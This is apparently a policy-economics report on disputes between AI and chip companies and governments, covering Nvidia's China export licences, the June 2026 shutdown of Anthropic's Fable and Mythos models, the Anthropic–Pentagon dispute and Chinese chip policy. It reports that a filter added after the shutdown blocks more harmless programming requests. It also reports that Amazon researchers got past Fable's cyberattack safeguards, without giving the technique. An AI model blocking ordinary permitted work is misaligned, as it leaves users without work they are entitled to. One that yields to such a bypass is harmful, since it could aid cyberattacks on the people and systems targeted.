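| 6 August: White House | Began issuing the licences about two days later, with the 15% payment |
| 3 December: Washington | Announced on 8 December that it would allow H200 sales |

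Three of the four decisions favored Nvidia. The timing suggests that lobbying may have influenced them, but a government about to make a decision that affects one company would probably talk to that company first anyway. The April dinner is useful evidence because it did not produce the result Nvidia wanted.

Huang argued publicly that sales to China serve the United States as well as Nvidia. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia also told Congress that it never made American customers wait so that it could serve foreign ones. If that is true, Chinese orders add to its revenue without depriving American customers. Officials appear to have accepted at least the logic of this claim, since they later required Nvidia to certify it in every application.

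### Which companies wanted which bills

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia and David Sacks at the White House opposed it, while Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it. Congress left it out of the final text in December, in the same week that Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

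Cloud companies had a commercial reason to support the bill, because it could lower the price they pay for chips. Suppose Nvidia has one chip left. One American cloud company would pay up to 65 for it, another American company would pay 55, and a Chinese company would pay 60. In an open auction, the first company wins but has to pay about 60 to outbid the Chinese buyer. If the bill gives American buyers priority, it only has to outbid the other American company, so it pays about 55. The same company gets the chip either way, but under the bill it pays about 5 less and Nvidia receives about 5 less. If the Chinese company would pay 70, it would win the open auction, so the bill would also change who gets the chip.

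The Commerce Department revived part of the idea in January 2026, when it made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. This version is easier to undo because the department can change its own rule without a vote in Congress. It also relies on Nvidia's account of its orders, although officials can check that account.

A cloud company that gained from the GAIN AI Act could still lose business under Representative Michael Lawler's bill, which would extend export controls to remote access, if it rents computing power to Chinese customers. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House has passed the bill. The November remote-access rule is more favourable to American cloud companies. They can avoid the new licence requirement in the five listed countries, which gives them an advantage over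 local data centres that need Nvidia to obtain a licence.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Chip companies would pay for this and might lose customers who disliked the tracking. In mid-November 2026, according to Tang, senators were still pursuing proposals to track AI chips and to let Congress review licences for China.

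The MATCH Act, which came before Congress in 2026, would press allied governments, including the Dutch and the Japanese, to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to Chinese chip factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose customers. American equipment makers would gain if the law stopped foreign competitors from making sales that Washington already forbids American companies to make, but they would lose if it also barred sales to factories they can still supply.

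| Measure | Who would gain commercially | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American cloud companies and model developers | Nvidia, AMD |
| Lawler's remote-access bill | Developers that compete with Chinese ones | Cloud companies with Chinese customers, Nvidia |
| Chip Security Act | Developers that compete with Chinese ones | Nvidia, AMD, server makers |
| MATCH Act | American equipment makers already barred from some sales | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

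Anthropic gains from most measures that restrict Chinese access to computing power, because it competes with Chinese developers and buys a great deal of computing power itself. Its leaders also say they fear the security consequences of a powerful Chinese AI industry, and the company's commercial interest doesn't make that fear insincere. Anthropic also takes some risk by arguing for controls, because Nvidia supplies some of its chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so it can disagree with Nvidia more easily than a developer with only one supplier.

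Some of the largest American technology companies wanted tighter rules on Nvidia, but they lost in December 2025 to an alliance of Nvidia and the White House. The split within the industry and the White House's support for Nvidia weaken any account in which industry defeats the state.

### Did Nvidia capture its regulator?

*Regulatory capture*, an idea the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, occurs when an agency serves the industry it is meant to regulate at the public's expense. Critics of the H20 and H200 decisions suspect something similar. Defenders reply that officials changed their view of the national interest, or traded some control over chips for Chinese concessions.

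The worked example shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose the firm's lobbying leads officials to give its profit an extra weight λ. They then choose the number of chips q to maximise

(1 + λ)(80 − q)q − dq

which gives

q = 40 − d/(2(1 + λ))

If officials put the harm per chip, d, at 50 and give profit no extra weight, they allow 15 chips. If lobbying makes them count profit twice, so that λ is 1, they allow 27.5. Officials who ignored lobbying would also allow 27.5 if they lowered their estimate of d to 25, or if they kept it at 50 but received a concession worth 25 for each chip. An observer who knows only the number of chips cannot tell which of these governments made the decision.

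The history of the controls rules out the strongest version of regulatory capture, in which Nvidia would control its regulator. The company lost $4.5 billion on the H20 days after its chief executive dined with the president. It also failed to get permission to sell Blackwell, and it now faces the remote-access rule.

A weaker version, in which λ is above zero but not very large, fits the evidence better. The H20 did not change between April and July 2025, and the government published no new assessment of its risks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. That could be a sign of capture, or he may have been carrying out a policy that the president had already announced. According to ABC News, Trump owned Nvidia stock. Most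 people with a broad portfolio of American shares do too, but Trump also decides what Nvidia may sell.

The events of November 2026 suggest the same thing. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the new rule long-awaited and a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. If the rule was ready and came out only when Huang lost his position, his influence had probably been delaying it. However, the affair also drew attention to Megaspeed and the possible diversion of chips, which could have raised officials' estimates of the harm.

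The administration was divided as well. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Treasury then helped write the remote-access rule. A company may have much more influence over one department than another, so a shift in power between departments can change policy even if nobody changes their mind.

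The main evidence that officials changed their view of the national interest is their own statements. Sacks and Lutnick argued for keeping China dependent on American technology. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Their argument predates the decisions and gives a coherent reason for them. But they had reason to use it even if it had not persuaded them, because officials would not publicly attribute a decision to a company's lobbying.

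The bargaining explanation works best for the H20. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the decision to resume sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. It works less well for the H200. The announcement followed a summit, but Beijing then blocked most deliveries for months, and a concession Beijing didn't want would have gained Washington very little. The remote-access rule doesn't look like a concession. According to Tang, the administration issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026, so it might have been meant as something to give up later in the talks.

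### Evidence that would settle the question

Outsiders have little information, partly because the law exempts export-control rules from the usual notice and public comment. When the Commerce Department changed its policy on the H200, it did not have to publish competing estimates of the chip's military value or answer objections. Several kinds of evidence could still help distinguish between the explanations.

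Internal assessments would be the most useful evidence. If officials had changed their minds about the harm from Nvidia's sales to China, analysts' estimates of that harm should have changed before the president's decision. If the estimates stayed the same, or changed only afterwards, that would suggest lobbying or bargaining. Congress could ask for the assessments and their dates.

Licence records would also help show whether the government as a whole had changed its view. The case that it had would be weak if the Departments of Defense, Energy and State regularly opposed H200 sales and Commerce or the White House overruled them. It would still be unclear whether the president had acted for Nvidia or for the sake of a trade deal.

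Another test for favouritism is how the government treats companies whose chief executives have less access to it. The January rule covers AMD's MI325X on the same terms as Nvidia's H200, which is some evidence against favouritism. But AMD may have benefited from Nvidia's lobbying without doing much of its own. A better test would compare how long officials took to decide similar licence applications from large and small exporters, and how many they approved.

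The next few months may also test these explanations. If the administration weakens the remote-access rule soon after Huang's return, with no new evidence about its effects and no Chinese concession, capture will look more likely. If it suspends the rule as part of an agreement with Beijing, that will support the bargaining explanation. If the rule survives both Huang's return and the trade talks, the most likely reason is that officials now see greater harm in Chinese access to American chips.

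### Does a levy give the government a stake in sales?

The levies might have led officials to favour sales because the government was being paid. In the worked example, suppose officials set a quota and also collect 25% of the revenue. They still want to allow 15 chips if they value a dollar of levy revenue the same as a dollar of the firm's profit, but 22 if they value it twice as much. A levy can therefore make a government more willing to allow sales, but only if officials value that money more than other gains to the country.

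So far the sums have been too small to noticeably change the federal budget. The 15% share of H20 sales was worth at most $9 million, and a full 25% of the October quarter's licensed sales would be $600 million.

The government would be more tempted by the revenue from chip sales to China if the market were larger. If Nvidia sold $50 billion of chips there each year, as Huang has suggested it could, a 25% levy would raise up to $12.5 billion. Even without a levy, the government would collect income tax, which came to 9.9% of Nvidia's revenue in financial year 2026. At that rate, $50 billion in sales would produce about $5 billion in tax, so the levy could more than triple the public revenue from each sale.

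The tariff goes to the Treasury, not to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the officials who review licences don't gain a larger budget by approving more. But the president, who made the main decisions on the H20 and the H200, can take political credit for the revenue.

The remote-access rule is evidence that the US government has not put revenue first. Closing the untaxed route through foreign data centres could raise more from the levy by pushing Chinese customers towards taxed H200s, but officials could not expect many to switch because Beijing was already refusing most of those chips. If Jefferies is right about the lost sales, and other customers don't replace them, the rule could cost $4 billion to $6 billion a year in income tax at Nvidia's recent rate. That is several times what the 25% tariff could have raised in the only quarter with substantial H200 sales.

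## Disputes between AI model providers and their government over who may use a model

Nvidia loses control of a chip once it ships it. Anthropic, OpenAI and most other American model developers keep their best models on computers they own or rent, and customers use them over the internet. The developer can therefore cut a customer off at any time, and a government can order it to do so. The US Commerce Department first did this in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, customers everywhere had lost access to both.

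### How access to a model differs from a chip

A developer can keep a model's *weights* (its trained parameters) to itself and sell access, or publish them.

| | Chip | Access to a hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more customer | Making another chip | The computing power the customer uses | Almost nothing |
| Can the seller take it back? | Rarely | Yes, within hours | No |
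| What the seller sees of its use | Very little | Every request, if it keeps records | Nothing |

A lower cost per customer does not by itself worsen the firm's conflict with its home state. In the earlier worked example, with harm at 50 per unit, cutting the production cost from 20 to zero raises the quantity the firm wants to sell from 40 to 50 and the quantity the home state wants from 15 to 25, so the gap between them stays at 25.

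A government may be more willing to allow a sale if it can withdraw access later. Suppose a foreign customer would bring in a profit of 30 a year for two years. The harm to the home state will be either 10 or 60 a year, with equal odds, and officials will learn which after the first year. If the customer buys a chip, the expected harm is 70 and the profit is 60, so the government should refuse. If the customer rents access, the home state still loses 5 on average in the first year, but the government can stop the sale if the harm turns out to be high. The second year then brings a net gain of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff is −5 + 10 = 5, so the government should allow the sale.

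Withdrawing access can't undo what a customer has already done, though. An attacker still knows about any software flaws the model has found, and a competitor that has collected the model's answers can still train its own model on them, a technique called *distillation*.

Model providers have a harder time checking who their customers are than chip sellers do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents as well as by logging in. An IP address suggests which country a user is in, but not their citizenship.

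A model provider can see far more of what its customers do than a chip company can, but officials still depend on the provider to tell them what it sees, as they do with Nvidia. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments are coming to rely on model providers as gatekeepers even though the providers' commercial incentives may not match public aims.

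### The controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations, for finding and repairing security flaws.

Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

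Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

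The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any *foreign person* access to either version. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, even if they live in the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone and left its older models running. With a few months' notice, it could probably have built a check and kept serving its American customers, so the shutdown resulted from the speed of the order as well as its scope.

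On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed under the licence requirement until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew it for both versions. Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

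Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releasing models, and reporting malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or give Anthropic a right to a hearing or an appeal.

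Anthropic also announced that government testers would get earlier access to its most capable models and promised computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconveniences customers.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

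White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account in a public post. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after he refused. According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Albergotti's source also said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this suspicion with the company, and the government has published no evidence for it.

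According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

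Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had revealed as minor and already known. The company said that no developer can yet make a model that is impossible to trick, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It later reported that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit that Fable had demonstrated.

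These are Anthropic's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not consider the original safeguards generally weak.

Anthropic tested what this bypass had unlocked, but officials also had to consider what a future one might unlock. An administration official said the government did not see other models as posing the same risk, because none was more capable than Mythos. A small gap in a very capable model's safeguards could be worrying even if a weaker model can reproduce everything the gap has let users obtain so far. But one narrow bypass does not show that a broad one is likely, and the government has not published its reasoning.

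Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure. It was the only one to receive an order but, unlike OpenAI, it had refused a request.

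*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that, days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for governments to have the power to stop dangerous models, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law protected firms from political favouritism. The disagreement was therefore not over whether governments should have this power.

### A control without a standard

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality.

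The Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. Lawler's bill would give the department clearer authority over remote access. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights best, but the weights of Fable and Mythos never left Anthropic's control. He thinks the law plausibly covers some dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

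An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. This threat is stronger than anything in the earlier screening example. Losing its newest model for a few weeks could cost a developer more than any likely fine under the export laws.

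A penalty makes a firm more careful only if being careful makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 1,000, and extra safety testing costs 50. If testing cuts the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 10%, it saves 100 on average and is worth doing. If officials act on any bypass, however minor, testing might cut the chance only from 20% to 18%. It would then save 20, less than it costs, and the firm would do better to spend the money on good relations with officials. Clear standards would therefore make the threat of a shutdown fairer and more effective at encouraging safety testing.

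Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could also discourage developers from being open with the government about future models. The terms of 30 June were meant to prevent this by requiring Anthropic to report malicious activity, but they don't bind its competitors.

### Costs to the firm and to allies

Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost in those 18 days. It had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, and Bove argues that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the offering. This gave the company a strong reason to settle even though it disputed the facts.

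The order also threatened the company's research. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. This conclusion overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Locking out a smaller group could still slow work on the safeguards the government wanted improved.

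Foreign customers had no part in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The order initially made no exception for allies. They cite *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, a Peterson Institute for International Economics analysis, for the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable.

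Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. That was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI, because allies have to trust a private company as well as its government.

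Few allies can respond to AI controls in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a reserve. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to protect American security could lead some customers to switch to the rival state's models.

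Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this began immediately. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a new open-weight model the day after the shutdown, promising access without borders, and a Japanese developer advertised a model free from the risk of export controls. Because training a model takes longer than a day, these releases show that competitors used the order in their marketing, but not that it led them to build the models. Chinese models' share of use on one large platform had already been growing since late 2024. The number of customers who left American providers because of the order is unknown.

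Even a modest loss of customers' trust could make a sale no longer worthwhile for the home state. In the two-year example, the power to cut off access made a sale worth 5 to the home state. If customers who fear a cut-off bring in a profit of only 25 a year instead of 30, the expected payoff falls to −2.5. Narrow, predictable controls would reduce this loss because most customers would have little reason to expect a cut-off.

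The US government's export controls also worked against its own programme to sell complete packages of American AI to allies, which President Trump had created in July 2025. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes this conflict. The officials who want the world to depend on American technology need foreign buyers to believe that it will stay available.

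### Firms that are stricter than their government

In the standard account of a security externality, the firm wants to sell and its home state wants to restrain it. Anthropic has several times wanted to hold back when its home state wanted it to sell.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by businesses based in China or in other countries where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those companies operate. American law did not require this. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its sales were running at about $5 billion a year. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to serve the Chinese military or to train competing models. The last reason is partly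 commercial, because a company that expects a customer to copy its product may earn more in the long run by refusing to sell.

Anthropic was also cautious with Mythos at first. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations because of the danger of cyberattacks, a restriction the law did not require. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that it released a public version less than three months later. By then the company believed its safeguards were good enough, but the government soon decided that they were not and would not allow the company to sell the model as freely as it wanted.

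The dispute with the Pentagon concerned the home state's own use of a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued in a public statement in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

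Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. According to CGTN (2026), company executives said the designation could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation.

Courts disagreed over the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. On 26 March a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against the company for its views. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while it heard that case, though it accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). According to MeriTalk, this left Anthropic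 shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. In August a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklist, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Each side has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they can't remove Amodei, and an army that needs a supplier's permission for lawful operations may find its tools unavailable in a crisis. But companies routinely decide what they will sell, and the Pentagon, which was already looking for other AI providers, could have bought from one of them. The designation went further than ending a contract by also restricting what defence contractors could use in their Pentagon work.

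The government's objective has more than one part. Officials wanted fewer limits on American military use and, in June, more limits on foreign use. Both would increase American power relative to rivals. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons apply to what a customer does, even if that customer is the home state.

### What the firm's objective has to include

A firm that cares only about this year's profit would not have turned away Chinese-owned customers or risked billions over two contract terms. The worked example can allow for this by giving the firm a cost of its own, b, for each unit it sells. Where the firm used to maximise (80 − q)q, it now maximises

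(80 − q)q − bq

and chooses q = (80 − b)/2. The home state still wants (80 − d)/2, where d is the harm to its security from each unit. The firm is stricter than its government whenever b is greater than d.

| Firm's own cost per unit, b | Harm to the home state per unit, d | Firm wants to sell | Home state wants sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
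| 60 | −20 | 10 | 50 |

The first row is the usual case. In the second row, the firm needs no supervision because it already holds back as much as the government wants. In the last two rows, the government wants more sales, so a levy or quota is useless. The government could instead offer a subsidy of b − d per unit, which is 10 in the third row and 80 in the fourth. A subsidy works only if the firm would accept money for the extra sales. Anthropic treated its two military limits as fixed, so the Pentagon used penalties instead.

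Reputation is one of several things that can make b larger than zero. Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than its competitors, and giving way on a public promise could drive away customers and investors. Protecting its reputation is still a way to seek profit, but over a longer period. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. If Amodei believed that giving in would reduce that value by 1%, or nearly $10 billion, refusing could have been the profitable choice even if it cost several billion.

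Employees can have the same effect without a majority on the board if enough of them object and might leave, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it.

A firm's leaders can also value a safety commitment for its own sake. This motive is hard to distinguish from concern for reputation, since both would often lead to the same choice. They should lead to different choices when keeping a promise becomes expensive and breaking it would attract little attention. The Pentagon dispute was too public to test this. Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, so the executives' estimate may overstate what it expected to lose by refusing.

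These costs can change quickly. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A government that relies on a firm's restraint takes a risk, since new managers, new investors or stronger competition could lower b without any change in the law. Anthropic's planned share sale may have this effect, because public shareholders may care less about the company's original aims.

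When Anthropic refuses customers, it gives up revenue but does little to restrict the rival state if another developer serves them instead. A firm that accepts some limits therefore has a commercial reason to want the law to impose them on everyone, and Anthropic's support for chip controls fits this pattern. Sacks regards Anthropic's warnings about AI as a way to use regulation against competitors.

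### American open-weight models

Meta pioneered the release of powerful open-weight models in the United States, and other American developers have followed. Giving a model away can make sense for a company like Meta, which earns its money from advertising. Meta benefits if outside programmers improve its models and if no competitor can charge it a high price for one. It doesn't bear any security harm that results when a rival state uses the same model.

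In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta's terms forbade this, but the company could not withdraw the researchers' copy. The version they used was already old and fairly weak, so the military gain was probably small, but Meta would be just as unable to recall a more capable model.

A home state has different reasons for accepting an open release than for accepting a sale. In the earlier formula d = k − r − s, r was the value of the research a sale funds. A free release brings in no direct revenue, so r is close to zero. The case for a free release then depends on the benefits to American users and on s, which here includes keeping foreign developers on American models instead of Chinese ones. The Trump administration made that case in its July 2025 AI plan, which encouraged open-weight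 releases.

Export controls have not so far applied to models whose weights are published. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also note that the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software. By 2000, the government had largely abandoned the restrictions.

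Governments have the least control over open-weight releases, which are also the hardest to reverse. The June order worked within hours because Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but people who had already downloaded the model could have kept running and sharing it. To stop an open release, officials have to identify the danger before publication, so early testing matters much more for open models than for hosted ones.

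## Chinese AI firms and the Chinese state

Chinese law can compel large AI companies to help the state, but the companies and the government often differ over which chips to buy and which people, businesses and models may leave the country. The companies almost never oppose Beijing in public, so outsiders often assume that they simply carry out state policy. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic sued the government in 2026 and Nvidia lobbied it openly.

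### Better chips now or a stronger chip industry later

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek compete with each other and with American developers, so they want the best hardware available today. The state also wants Huawei and other domestic chipmakers to improve. Chipmakers improve partly by selling chips and fixing the problems customers find, so an order for a Huawei chip benefits China in a way the buyer doesn't take into account.

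Suppose that, for training models, a developer gains 60 from an Nvidia chip and 10 from a domestic one. For running finished models, where the domestic chip is closer in quality, it gains 40 from the Nvidia chip and 25 from the domestic one. The state counts the same gains but adds 30 for every domestic order.

| Use | Nvidia chip | Domestic chip, to the developer | Domestic chip, to the state | Developer prefers | State prefers |
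|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | 60 | 10 | 40 | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Running models | 40 | 25 | 55 | Nvidia | Domestic |

A government with these values would allow imports of Nvidia chips for training and reserve the other orders for domestic makers. As long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, imports don't reduce its orders, so the state should allow them for both uses unless officials fear that imports would discourage investment in new chip factories.

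### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. Accounts of what officials told Chinese buyers come only from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

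Companies seem to have complied, since Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to only about $60 million. But they had already bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the American restriction in April, so complying may not have hurt them much.

The H200 is a much better chip for training, and giving it up would set developers back more. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and that other officials had told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. Beijing published no ban. Reuters then reported that officials had conditionally approved several hundred thousand H200s for a few large companies. Few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by July, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

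That month Beijing reportedly offered a clearer exception. Companies could apply for H200s by stating how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use the chips for training and prioritize Chinese processors for running models, the same division as in the example. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training hardware, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

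James reported after the first deliveries in August that most of the H200s Washington allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources.

The same report estimates that about 600,000 more H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in Nvidia's accounts for the October quarter. Nvidia or its suppliers may still own most of the chips, or the estimate may be too high.

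### How Chinese companies responded

Three of Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had entered China despite the restrictions, through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington had legalised sales in the meantime, which should have lowered the price, so the increase suggests that demand had grown quickly and that Beijing's restrictions were now limiting supply.

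ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The orders suggest that the companies had not accepted the state's preference for domestic chips, though Beijing could still block the cards.

Renting computing power abroad avoids Chinese customs. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. Chinese chipmakers lose potential orders as a result, but Beijing has published no general ban on the practice. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promised quick, automatic licences for technology that Chinese companies send to computing centres they build and run abroad. The ministry did not mention rented centres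 in that promise, but the policy suggests that officials want Chinese developers to have computing power even when it is in another country.

Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access now threatens this route as well. At the start of December, Beijing was limiting what Chinese developers could import, Washington was limiting what they could rent, and Nvidia had stopped selling them the H200.

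### Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a company started in China, for about $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore after raising $75 million from investors led by the American firm Benchmark, and registering there got around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

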